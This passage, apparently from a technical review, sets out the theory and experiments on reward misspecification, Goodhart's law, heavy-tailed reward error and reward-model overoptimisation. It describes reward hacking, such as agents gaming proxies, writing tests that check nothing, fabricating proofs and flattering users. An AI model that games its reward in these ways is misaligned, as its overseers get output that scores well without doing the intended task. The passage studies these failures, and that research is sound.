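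This obstacle holds in principle, but it rests on a very strict definition. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank a single pair of policies in opposite order, even if the loss is tiny or training would never reach either policy. The definition also counts harmless pairs. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would have a low proxy reward and a high true one, but a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover such a policy.

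In the laptop example, always recommending the right laptop earns the highest possible proxy reward and is also the best policy by the true measure. Training would do harm only if it left the assistant guessing. That could happen if the assistant couldn't learn to identify the right laptop more than one time in ten, because guessing would then be the highest-scoring policy it could learn. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all policies, but it doesn't predict which policies training will find or how bad they will be.

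### Goals that a step-by-step reward can't express

Some goals can't be expressed as a Markov reward, which depends only on the present step and not on what happened earlier. For these goals, the designer has no true reward function of this kind to approximate. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, they prove that no Markov reward expresses certain tasks in certain environments.

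Their basic counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent should take each action in exactly one state. A care robot that must give a patient one tablet a day, in either the morning or the evening, has this kind of task. Suppose the robot observes only the time of day. Let m and e be the extra rewards for giving a tablet in the morning and in the evening. Either single dose must score higher than no dose, so m and e must both be positive. But two doses then score m + e, which is more than either single dose, so any reward that makes the robot prefer one tablet to none makes it prefer two to one.

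The problem goes away if the robot's state includes whether it has already given the tablet. A richer way of writing objectives also solves it. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that Markov rewards can't produce this kind of ranking but reward machines, which keep a limited record of past events, can. Linear temporal logic, which states conditions on the order of events, can too. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards used together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the tablet, one score could require at least one dose and another could allow at most one.

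This is therefore a limitation of a particular notation. Abel and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that, given a finite environment and a task, either construct a suitable Markov reward or determine that none exists. But the designer must already have a precise statement of the task to use them.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a person's preferences must be like for any reward function to represent them. They start with preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Four conditions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern:

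- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

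If her preferences meet these conditions, a utility function represents them. A designer can turn that function into a reward by setting the reward at each step to the change in utility since the previous step. But calculating that change may require remembering everything that has happened.

A Markov reward needs a fifth condition. Roughly, adding the same event to the start of two histories may shrink the difference in their value but may not reverse their order. The tablet example breaks this condition when the robot observes only the time. Giving a tablet in the evening is better than withholding it, but if a morning dose is added to both histories, giving the evening tablet becomes worse than withholding it. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five conditions together are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward. Whether a reward function can express human goals therefore depends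 partly on whether people's preferences meet these conditions.

### Values that don't form one ranking

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that human preferences usually can't be written out as a complete objective, because they are vague, vary with context and leave many unusual cases undecided. People and cultures also disagree about what truthfulness or ethical behaviour requires. Even one person rarely has a coherent utility function, and Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which people systematically violated von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for having one. They conclude that every explicit objective will misstate what its designer intends, and that any approach based purely on maximisation must eventually fail.

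They add that training wouldn't fully satisfy even a correct objective. A model of limited size can't represent every function, its training data are a finite sample, and the search for good parameters stops before it finds the best ones.

The argument that people's preferences are incoherent is weaker when applied to approval in hindsight than to ordinary choices. A customer might choose the cheaper laptop when the shop lists prices first and the faster one when it lists speeds first. No ranking of the laptops alone fits both choices. But after learning that the order influenced her, she might call one choice a mistake, and her informed preferences could then be consistent. If she stands by both, the designer has no single ranking to capture. Even if some error in the objective is certain, it may not be large. An objective that misstates a few unusual cases could still produce results that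 people approve of if the system rarely encounters those cases.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes a conflict that better information may not resolve. He draws on work by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. One of Arrhenius's theorems uses four principles, each of which many people find plausible:

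1. Some population of people with equally excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
2. It doesn't make things worse to improve everyone's life and also add people whose lives are worth living.
3. If enough badly off people live alongside a well-off group, it would be at least as good for everyone to be equally well off at a level between the two, even one only slightly above the lower.
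4. If two populations are the same size and one has perfect equality, it is better if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.

Suppose the excellent population in principle 1 is a million people with a welfare of 100. By principle 2, raising their welfare to 101 and adding a vast number of people at 1 is no worse. By principle 3, moving everyone to 2 is again no worse if the added group is large enough. By principle 4, raising everyone to 3 is better. The vast population at 3 is therefore better than the original million. But a life at 3 is still barely worth living, so by principle 1 the original million are at least as good. These conclusions contradict each other, so no consistent ranking can satisfy all four principles.

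Eckersley argues that learning the objective from human judgements wouldn't avoid this conflict, because people who hold all four principles will express it in their comparisons. If the learned function still ranks every outcome, it must violate at least one of the principles.

Some philosophers respond by giving up a principle, usually the first. If people came to endorse that on reflection, a consistent objective could still capture their values, so the theorem rules one out in principle only for those who continue to hold all four. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build a choice between the principles into a system now, while there is so much uncertainty and so little political agreement. The theorem concerns decisions that affect how many people exist and how well they live. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between goods such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, but his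 argument doesn't prove that they arise for every pair of goals.

Eckersley recommends that systems making high-stakes decisions use objectives that express uncertainty. An objective could leave some outcomes unranked, but it would have to leave at least two of the four comparisons in the cycle uncertain, because any three of them together contradict the fourth.

It could instead assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every such ranking breaks at least one principle, so the probabilities of breaking each of the four must add up to at least 100%. At least one principle therefore has at least a 25% chance of being broken, or at least a 1/n chance in a cycle of n steps. The system also needs a rule for what to do when its objective doesn't identify a best action. It could wait, ask a person, choose at random or search for a clearly better option, but Eckersley considers none of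 these ideal.

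## Why does a good measure fail once it is optimised?

A designer who can't write out the full objective usually optimises a measure that has tracked it so far. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is now better known in a broader wording that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

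Neither wording explains why the relationship should break, or whether the outcome will be worse than if nobody had optimised at all. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- **Regressional.** The measure is partly noise, so picking whatever scores highest also picks large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are probably good players, but they stand out less for their play than for their height.
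- **Extremal.** The measure tracked the goal over an ordinary range, and optimisation goes beyond that range. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings stop predicting damage in the worst storms.
- **Causal.** The measure and the goal usually occur together, but raising the measure doesn't bring about the goal. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), long answers tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long. Training that rewards length produces longer answers that are no more informative.
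- **Adversarial.** Someone with different goals exploits the measure. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

These categories overlap. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the first three to coding agents and puts nearly the same behaviour under two of them. Its extremal example is raising a coverage score with tests that check nothing, and its causal example is writing passing tests without doing the work that normally makes code correct. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's original list, objects that the regressional case doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's law was about. The arithmetic gives this objection some support, because in the regressional case optimisation keeps helping even as the measure becomes less informative.

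### Choosing the best of a thousand

Suppose a system generates many options, each with a true value V and a score U = V + X, where X is the error in the score. V and X are independent standard normal variables, so each averages 0 and lies between −1 and 1 about 68% of the time. The system keeps the option with the highest score, a method that language model developers call best-of-n sampling.

The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.24 on average. The variances of V and X add, so U has a standard deviation of √2, and the best of 1,000 options has a U of about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. V and X have the same distribution, so each accounts for half of this U on average, and the chosen option has a V of about 2.3.

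| Options compared | Average U of the chosen option | Its average V | Average V if the system could select on V directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The chosen option is worth only half its score, so a designer who trusted the scores would expect twice the value they got. Halving every score would correct the estimate but wouldn't change which option comes first. Selecting on U still achieves about 71% of what selecting on V would, however many options the system compares, and a wider search always finds a better option on average.

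The measure becomes less informative among the highest-scoring options. The correlation between U and V is 0.71 across all options, but only about 0.25 among the top thousandth by score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal errors this correlation goes to zero as the cutoff rises, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the pattern benign when the correlation vanishes but the goal still rises towards its maximum. They call it weak when the goal stalls below its maximum, and strong when optimisation drives the goal to its minimum.

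### When a few errors are enormous

The benign result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Suppose V is still standard normal, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x ≥ 1. Then one error in 1,000 exceeds 10, and one in a million exceeds 100.

An option that scores 5 then has an average true value of about 1.1, compared with about 0.4 for an option that scores 10 and about 0.04 for one that scores 100. The best of 1,000 options typically scores around 11, and the best of a million around 110. A search a thousand times wider therefore finds an option with a much higher score but a lower true value.

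The two cases differ in how a high score is most likely to arise. If value and error are both normal, a total of 10 is about 72 billion times more likely to come from 5 + 5 than from a value of 0 and an error of 10. With the heavy-tailed error, a value of 0 and an error of 10 is about 17,000 times more likely than 5 + 5, so a very high score mainly indicates a huge error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a similar case, in which the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal rises, then falls sharply to where it would have been with no selection. By their rough rule, keeping less than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive even when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 before selection.

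### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that developers can't rely on the KL penalty in RLHF if the reward is heavy-tailed. Some policies then get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, but their true value is about the same as the starting policy's.

To see how, suppose the starting policy's outputs earn a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy raises the combined probability of all outputs scoring above some threshold, and leaves everything else in the same proportions:

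| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in a million | 1.5 million | 0.00007 |

In the last row, the policy still draws 999,999 outputs in a million from the same distribution as before, so it is hardly any more useful, although its average reward has risen by 1.5 million. With a heavy tail, extreme outputs are common enough to begin with that the logarithm in the KL formula grows more slowly than the reward. If the reward were standard normal instead, outputs with a reward above 1,000 would be so improbable that giving them a 1% chance would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

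The proof assumes that the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy and has a finite average. It also assumes that each action always has the same effect in a given state and that the reward depends only on the final state. Language models fit these last two assumptions, because each chosen word extends the text and the reward model scores the finished reply. The error can depend on the true value in any way. For the true value to end up no higher than under the starting policy, it must be light-tailed, and the KL divergence must approach zero.

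Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy's true value grow without limit if true value and error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit.

The catastrophic policies exist, but training may not find them. With a fixed penalty on KL divergence, Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could leave room for real improvement. They worry more about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed target, because once the average reward is high, the policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary replies good.

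A reward with an upper and lower limit rules out the catastrophe but can introduce a different error. If developers put a lower limit on the reward of a stock-trading system, for example, a ruinous loss can receive the same reward as a large one. Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence, which counts large increases in probability more heavily than KL does, also limits how far the reward can inflate.

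### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. The larger, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked approximately normally distributed. The smaller model's scores for strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models use to build text) also looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to interpret.

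They also searched directly for text that Starling would score highly. The best string they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Nothing in these tests resembled the low-KL exploits in the table.

Later measurements mostly agree. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026), the top fifth of scores from a Skywork reward model fitted a normal curve in every case plotted, although the rest of the distribution was skewed and had several peaks. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) found that scores from three reward models looked like a mixture of two normal distributions. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), scores for four prompts were not normal, but their longer tail was on the low side, which matters little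 to a system that selects high scores.

These measurements cover only the reward, but the theory also concerns the error, which nobody can observe without knowing the true value. Value and error could both have heavy tails that cancel out, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual. A sample of a few thousand texts also gives little information about the one-in-a-billion output that a hard enough search might find.

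El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy tails are more likely when a system changes the people it serves. In a small simulation, an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever she has already seen. The measure used to choose the algorithm underestimates how fast her tastes drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. But the version that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, while the highest score any version achieved on the goal was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as strong evidence about real systems, because the simulation is so simple.

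### Errors that depend on quality

Light tails aren't enough if the error depends on the true value, V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the score is exact for every option whose V is above 1 or below −1. For options in between, the score includes a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every value of V.

To score 10, an option must either be truly worth 10, which is ten standard deviations above average, or be middling with an error of about 9, which is only four and a half standard deviations. The second is more likely, so the system selects middling options, and their true value can never exceed 1 however high it sets the threshold. The paper gives this limit as 0, though a direct calculation gives 1. With either limit, selecting harder stops helping beyond a certain point.

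Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found a similar effect for problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of right answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, best-of-n sampling improves accuracy at first. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up when the number of samples is roughly

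n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and the standard deviation is 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, n* is about 3,000. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 instead, n* is only about 7. As the number of samples grows far beyond n*, accuracy falls towards zero, even though right answers still score higher on average. The formula gives only a rough estimate of the number of samples at which accuracy peaks.

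Optimising a measure can make outcomes much worse, rather than just stalling progress. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the measure's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has the heaviest tail for the worst options. Selecting more strongly on the measure then lowers the expected value of the goal without limit.

Gao and colleagues saw true performance decline under optimisation, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the decline may have happened because outputs with large errors also tend to be poor ones, but they say it isn't yet clear why that would be.

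The effect of optimisation also depends on whether the overrated outputs are common or rare at the start. In a small worked example, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies for the same task, both of which overrate some output by as much as 0.9. One overrates poor outputs that are rare at first, and optimising it raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67 before it falls again. The other overrates an output that is already common, and optimising it lowers the true reward from the start.

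### Spending what the measure leaves out

A measure can be perfectly accurate about what it covers and still fail because of what it omits. Suppose the shop's assistant has 10 minutes with each customer. It spends x minutes explaining what a product can do and y minutes finding out whether the product suits the customer, so x + y = 10. The true utility is ln x + ln y, so the first minutes of either activity are worth more than later ones, but the proxy includes only x.

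| x (the proxy) | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |
| 9.999999 | 0.000001 | −11.51 |

Until x reaches 5, the proxy and the true utility rise together, because the assistant still has plenty of minutes to give up. After that, each extra minute of explanation lowers the true utility. As y approaches zero, the true utility falls without limit, while the proxy gains almost nothing.

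The theorem by Skalse and colleagues left open whether training would ever reach a harmful policy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, identify conditions under which optimisation must eventually do harm. In their model, a robot changes a world with several attributes, and its proxy includes only some of them. The conditions are:

- True utility is continuous and rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes.
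- The attributes compete for limited resources, so raising one indefinitely requires lowering another.
- For any level of utility, the set of possible states at or above that level is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- An omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- The robot keeps going until the proxy approaches its highest attainable value.

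Under these conditions, optimisation eventually pushes true utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. This guarantee requires compactness, since without it a robot can maximise some incomplete proxies without pushing true utility arbitrarily low. Diminishing returns make the set compact, given two further technical assumptions about how the attributes combine.

When the theorem's conditions do not hold, optimising the measure can do little or no harm. If the true utility were x + y, moving minutes from one activity to the other would leave it unchanged. If the shop required at least one minute on the customer's needs, true utility could fall no lower than ln 9, or about 2.2. The theorem also does not establish how soon harm begins, and the early gains may be large.

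Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask whether people can avoid the harm by updating the proxy. If the robot may waste resources, people can't guarantee any gain, because the robot could destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny increase in the proxy. The safest choice is then to switch it off at once. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only as much as it must to raise the proxy.

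With an efficient robot, the person should reward the attributes that currently add most to utility for the resources they use. Any gain in this proxy near the present state is then a gain in utility. If the person updates the proxy often enough relative to how fast the robot changes the world, utility keeps rising until the most valuable omitted attribute matters as much as those in the proxy. In the shop, that means rewarding x until the two activities take five minutes each. If the shop checks after every half-minute shift and so stops at 5.5 minutes, it loses only about 0.01 of utility.

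If the robot can also hold every omitted attribute constant, a proxy that always includes the most and least valuable attributes leads to the best possible state. But these results assume that the person knows how much each attribute currently matters, can see what has changed, and can still alter the objective. The model shows why a fixed, incomplete proxy is dangerous under its assumptions, but much of the difficulty then lies in getting that knowledge.

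### Compression as a general explanation

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, propose a single explanation for many such failures, which they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It has three parts:

1. Human aims depend on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and a reward function compresses them into one score. Different behaviours can therefore receive the same score, as when a checker gives a valid proof and a fabricated one equal marks.
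2. Training searches hard for high scores, and it tends to find the behaviours that earn them most cheaply. Fabricating a proof may be easier than finding one.
3. When developers update the evaluator and the policy together, the two may settle into shared blind spots instead of removing them.

The first two parts fit the omission model well. If time were unlimited, many combinations of x and y could have the same proxy score, and optimisation sacrifices whatever doesn't affect the score to raise the score. The third part is about repeated rounds of training, which none of the models above include.

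Wang and colleagues go further and describe reward hacking as an inevitable consequence of optimising compressed objectives. The examples above don't support a claim that strong. The reward for chess compresses a whole game into one number without losing anything that matters to the player. In the case with normal errors, U combines two quantities in one score, and selecting on it still helps. Compression does harm when it discards something that matters and that the policy can easily give up.

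For now, the account is best treated as a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues support it by sorting known failures into its categories, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. A stronger test would hold the amount of optimisation fixed, vary how much the evaluator leaves out, and measure whether exploitation changes as predicted.

### When optimising a proxy does no harm

Fully optimising a proxy is safe if the policies that score best on it are also the best by the true objective. It is wasteful but still useful if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value. Leaving something out of the proxy is harmless as long as the system can't sacrifice it for a higher score.

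Some errors are also harmless because training moves away from the outputs they affect. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy-gradient training, which is how the shop's assistant learned to flatter. An output that scores below the policy's starting average generally doesn't become more likely. If the average rating is 4 and the reward model gives an abusive reply a 3 when it deserves a 1, training will still usually make that reply rarer. An equally large error that raised a reply from 3 to 5 would make it more common.

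A proxy that eventually fails may still be safe to optimise for a while. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for two methods of choosing among sampled replies, true reward either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once as optimisation increases. If it rises and then falls, the best place to stop is at the peak. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so the designer needs separate evidence about true value to find it.

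## What happens to true performance as a proxy is optimised harder?

To study how optimising a proxy affects true performance, researchers can run experiments in which they choose a second score to represent true performance. They train a system on the proxy, keep the second score out of training, and record both as optimisation continues. The best-known results date from 2022 to 2024, and several groups have since looked for similar results in newer language models.

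### A reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model. It chose the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those choices to serve as proxies for the gold model. They then optimised a language model against one of these proxies and recorded the gold score of its replies.

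They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With the starting policy's gold score set to 0, two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

Here a governs the early gains, and b governs how strongly further optimisation eats into them. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n sampling gives these results:

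| d | Replies compared (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | About 150 | 1 |
| 3 | About 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | About 24 million | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. Choosing from 22,000 replies is no better than choosing from six. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

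With the same a and b, the formula for reinforcement learning peaks at a d of about 20. The actual coefficients differ between the methods, but reinforcement learning needed much more divergence for the same gain. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked more alike. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

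Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, the coefficients a and b both changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was the same for every proxy size, and b fell as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to extremal errors, which appear as optimisation produces replies unlike those the proxy learned from. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but true performance peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

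More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced the decline, but the coefficients followed no clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Training on four times as many new comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes a formula for the effect of data. Suppose the gold scores of possible replies are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each reply suits a given prompt with probability p. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, the average gain over the starting policy can't exceed

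σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The data impose a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies and give no information about any others. If p is 1 and K is large, increasing M from 1,000 to a million raises the limit only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. The formula implies that developers should let K grow with the logarithm of M, because a smaller K wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

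The experiments behind this formula used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) fitted the peak gain with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for a line in ln M and 0.571 for a line in M. The returns to more data clearly diminish, but the exact formula is less certain. The researchers tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled replies, and did not train a policy or use human preferences.

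The curve also appears with methods that train a policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with the policy's win rate as judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of replies didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

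Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons during training. If k rounds each cover an equal share of d, and a and b stay the same, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of b d ln k. With the invented values and d = 20, four rounds would add 6.9 to a score of 5.0. Gao and colleagues did not test this. Wang and colleagues report that retraining slows over-optimisation, but that the gains shrink with each round.

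### Sudden drops as agents become more capable

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true performance declined smoothly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that it can also collapse abruptly. They trained agents in four simulated environments:

- In a traffic simulator, the agent controls some of the cars on a highway.
- In a model of a COVID epidemic, it tightens or relaxes social distancing rules.
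- In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river.
- In a model of a patient with type 1 diabetes, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give.

They wrote a true reward and at least one flawed proxy for each environment, making nine proxies in all, and sorted the flaws into three kinds. As they increased the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment, the proxy reward generally rose. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies:

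| Kind of flaw | Example from traffic | Proxies for which true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right considerations with the wrong importance | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological: a different quantity stands in for the same idea | Average speed replaces average commute time | 3 of 4 |
| Scope: the proxy covers only part of the area or period that matters | Speed counts only near the merge | 1 of 1 |

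Nine proxies are too few to show which kind of flaw is worst. For four of the five harmful proxies, the true reward dropped sharply at a particular network size, where the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

The clearest case involves cars joining a highway from a side road. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the side road, so the highway traffic never had to slow down. Stopping a car can raise the average speed, which is the proxy, while making the average trip longer. Suppose ten cars each have 10 km to travel. If one merges and all ten drive at 50 km/h, the average speed is 50 km/h and each trip takes 12 minutes. If that car stops and the other nine drive at 60 km/h, the average speed rises to 54 km/h. But if the stopped car waits for an hour, the average trip takes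 more than 15 minutes.

A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of this. Checking whether the proxy and the true reward were correlated wouldn't have been enough either, because the correlation was positive in most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, including ones where the agent exploited the proxy. They also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector did poorly on at least one task.

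Longer training could also lower true reward, as larger networks did. In Riverraid, an agent penalised too little for jerky movement improved on both the proxy and true rewards at first, then lost true reward as training continued. In the traffic task, finer control over the cars' acceleration also lowered true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

### Why the true reward turns downward

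*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) offers a geometric explanation for the turning point. As in Skalse and colleagues' theorem, each policy is a point in a space of action frequencies. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides, and each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. Training moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side of the region. The policy then moves along that side in a direction that still raises the proxy.

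If the proxy's direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the first stretch raises both rewards, but the slide along the side may not. In an invented example, x and y can't be negative and their sum can't exceed 9. The proxy reward is 2x + y and the true reward is x + 2y, so their directions are 37° apart.

| Stage of training | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
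| Policy reaches the side | 6 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Policy reaches the corner | 9 | 0 | 18 | 9 |

If the true reward were 3x + 2y instead, which is only 7° from the proxy, the slide would raise it from 24 to 27. A decline in true reward is therefore less likely when the angle is small, but it becomes more likely with harder optimisation because each new side turns the policy further from the proxy's direction.

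To estimate how often a decline occurs, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments, such as grids and branching trees, along with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which they call common but not universal. The figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often a carefully designed proxy would fail.

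*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* also gives a rule for stopping training before the true reward falls. The designer first estimates θ, the largest plausible angle between the true and proxy reward directions. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance travelled falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example, that length is √5, or about 2.24, so the threshold for an angle of 37° is about 1.34. The first stretch gains 2.24 per unit and the slide only 0.71, so training stops at the side, where the true reward peaks.

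This caution sacrifices reward when the proxy is better than feared. If the true reward is 3x + 2y, the same rule stops at 24 and gives up the last 3 points. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a sound estimate of θ. If the real angle is larger than the designer allowed for, the true reward may fall as far as it would have without the rule.

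### The same curve with rubrics and AI judges

Many developers now use rubrics to train language models on open-ended questions. A rubric lists weighted criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, such as mentioning a drug's side effects. A second language model judges which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in this way and tested them on questions outside the training set. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token. On medical questions, the largest model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The smaller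 models' gold scores also peaked and then fell.

Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by ignoring a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model couldn't always rely on satisfying the same criterion. When they dropped about half the criteria, the largest model lost 16.4 points on science questions instead of 21.5.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At each checkpoint, they measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three of a panel of leading models from different companies. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between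 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, showed the same difference. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

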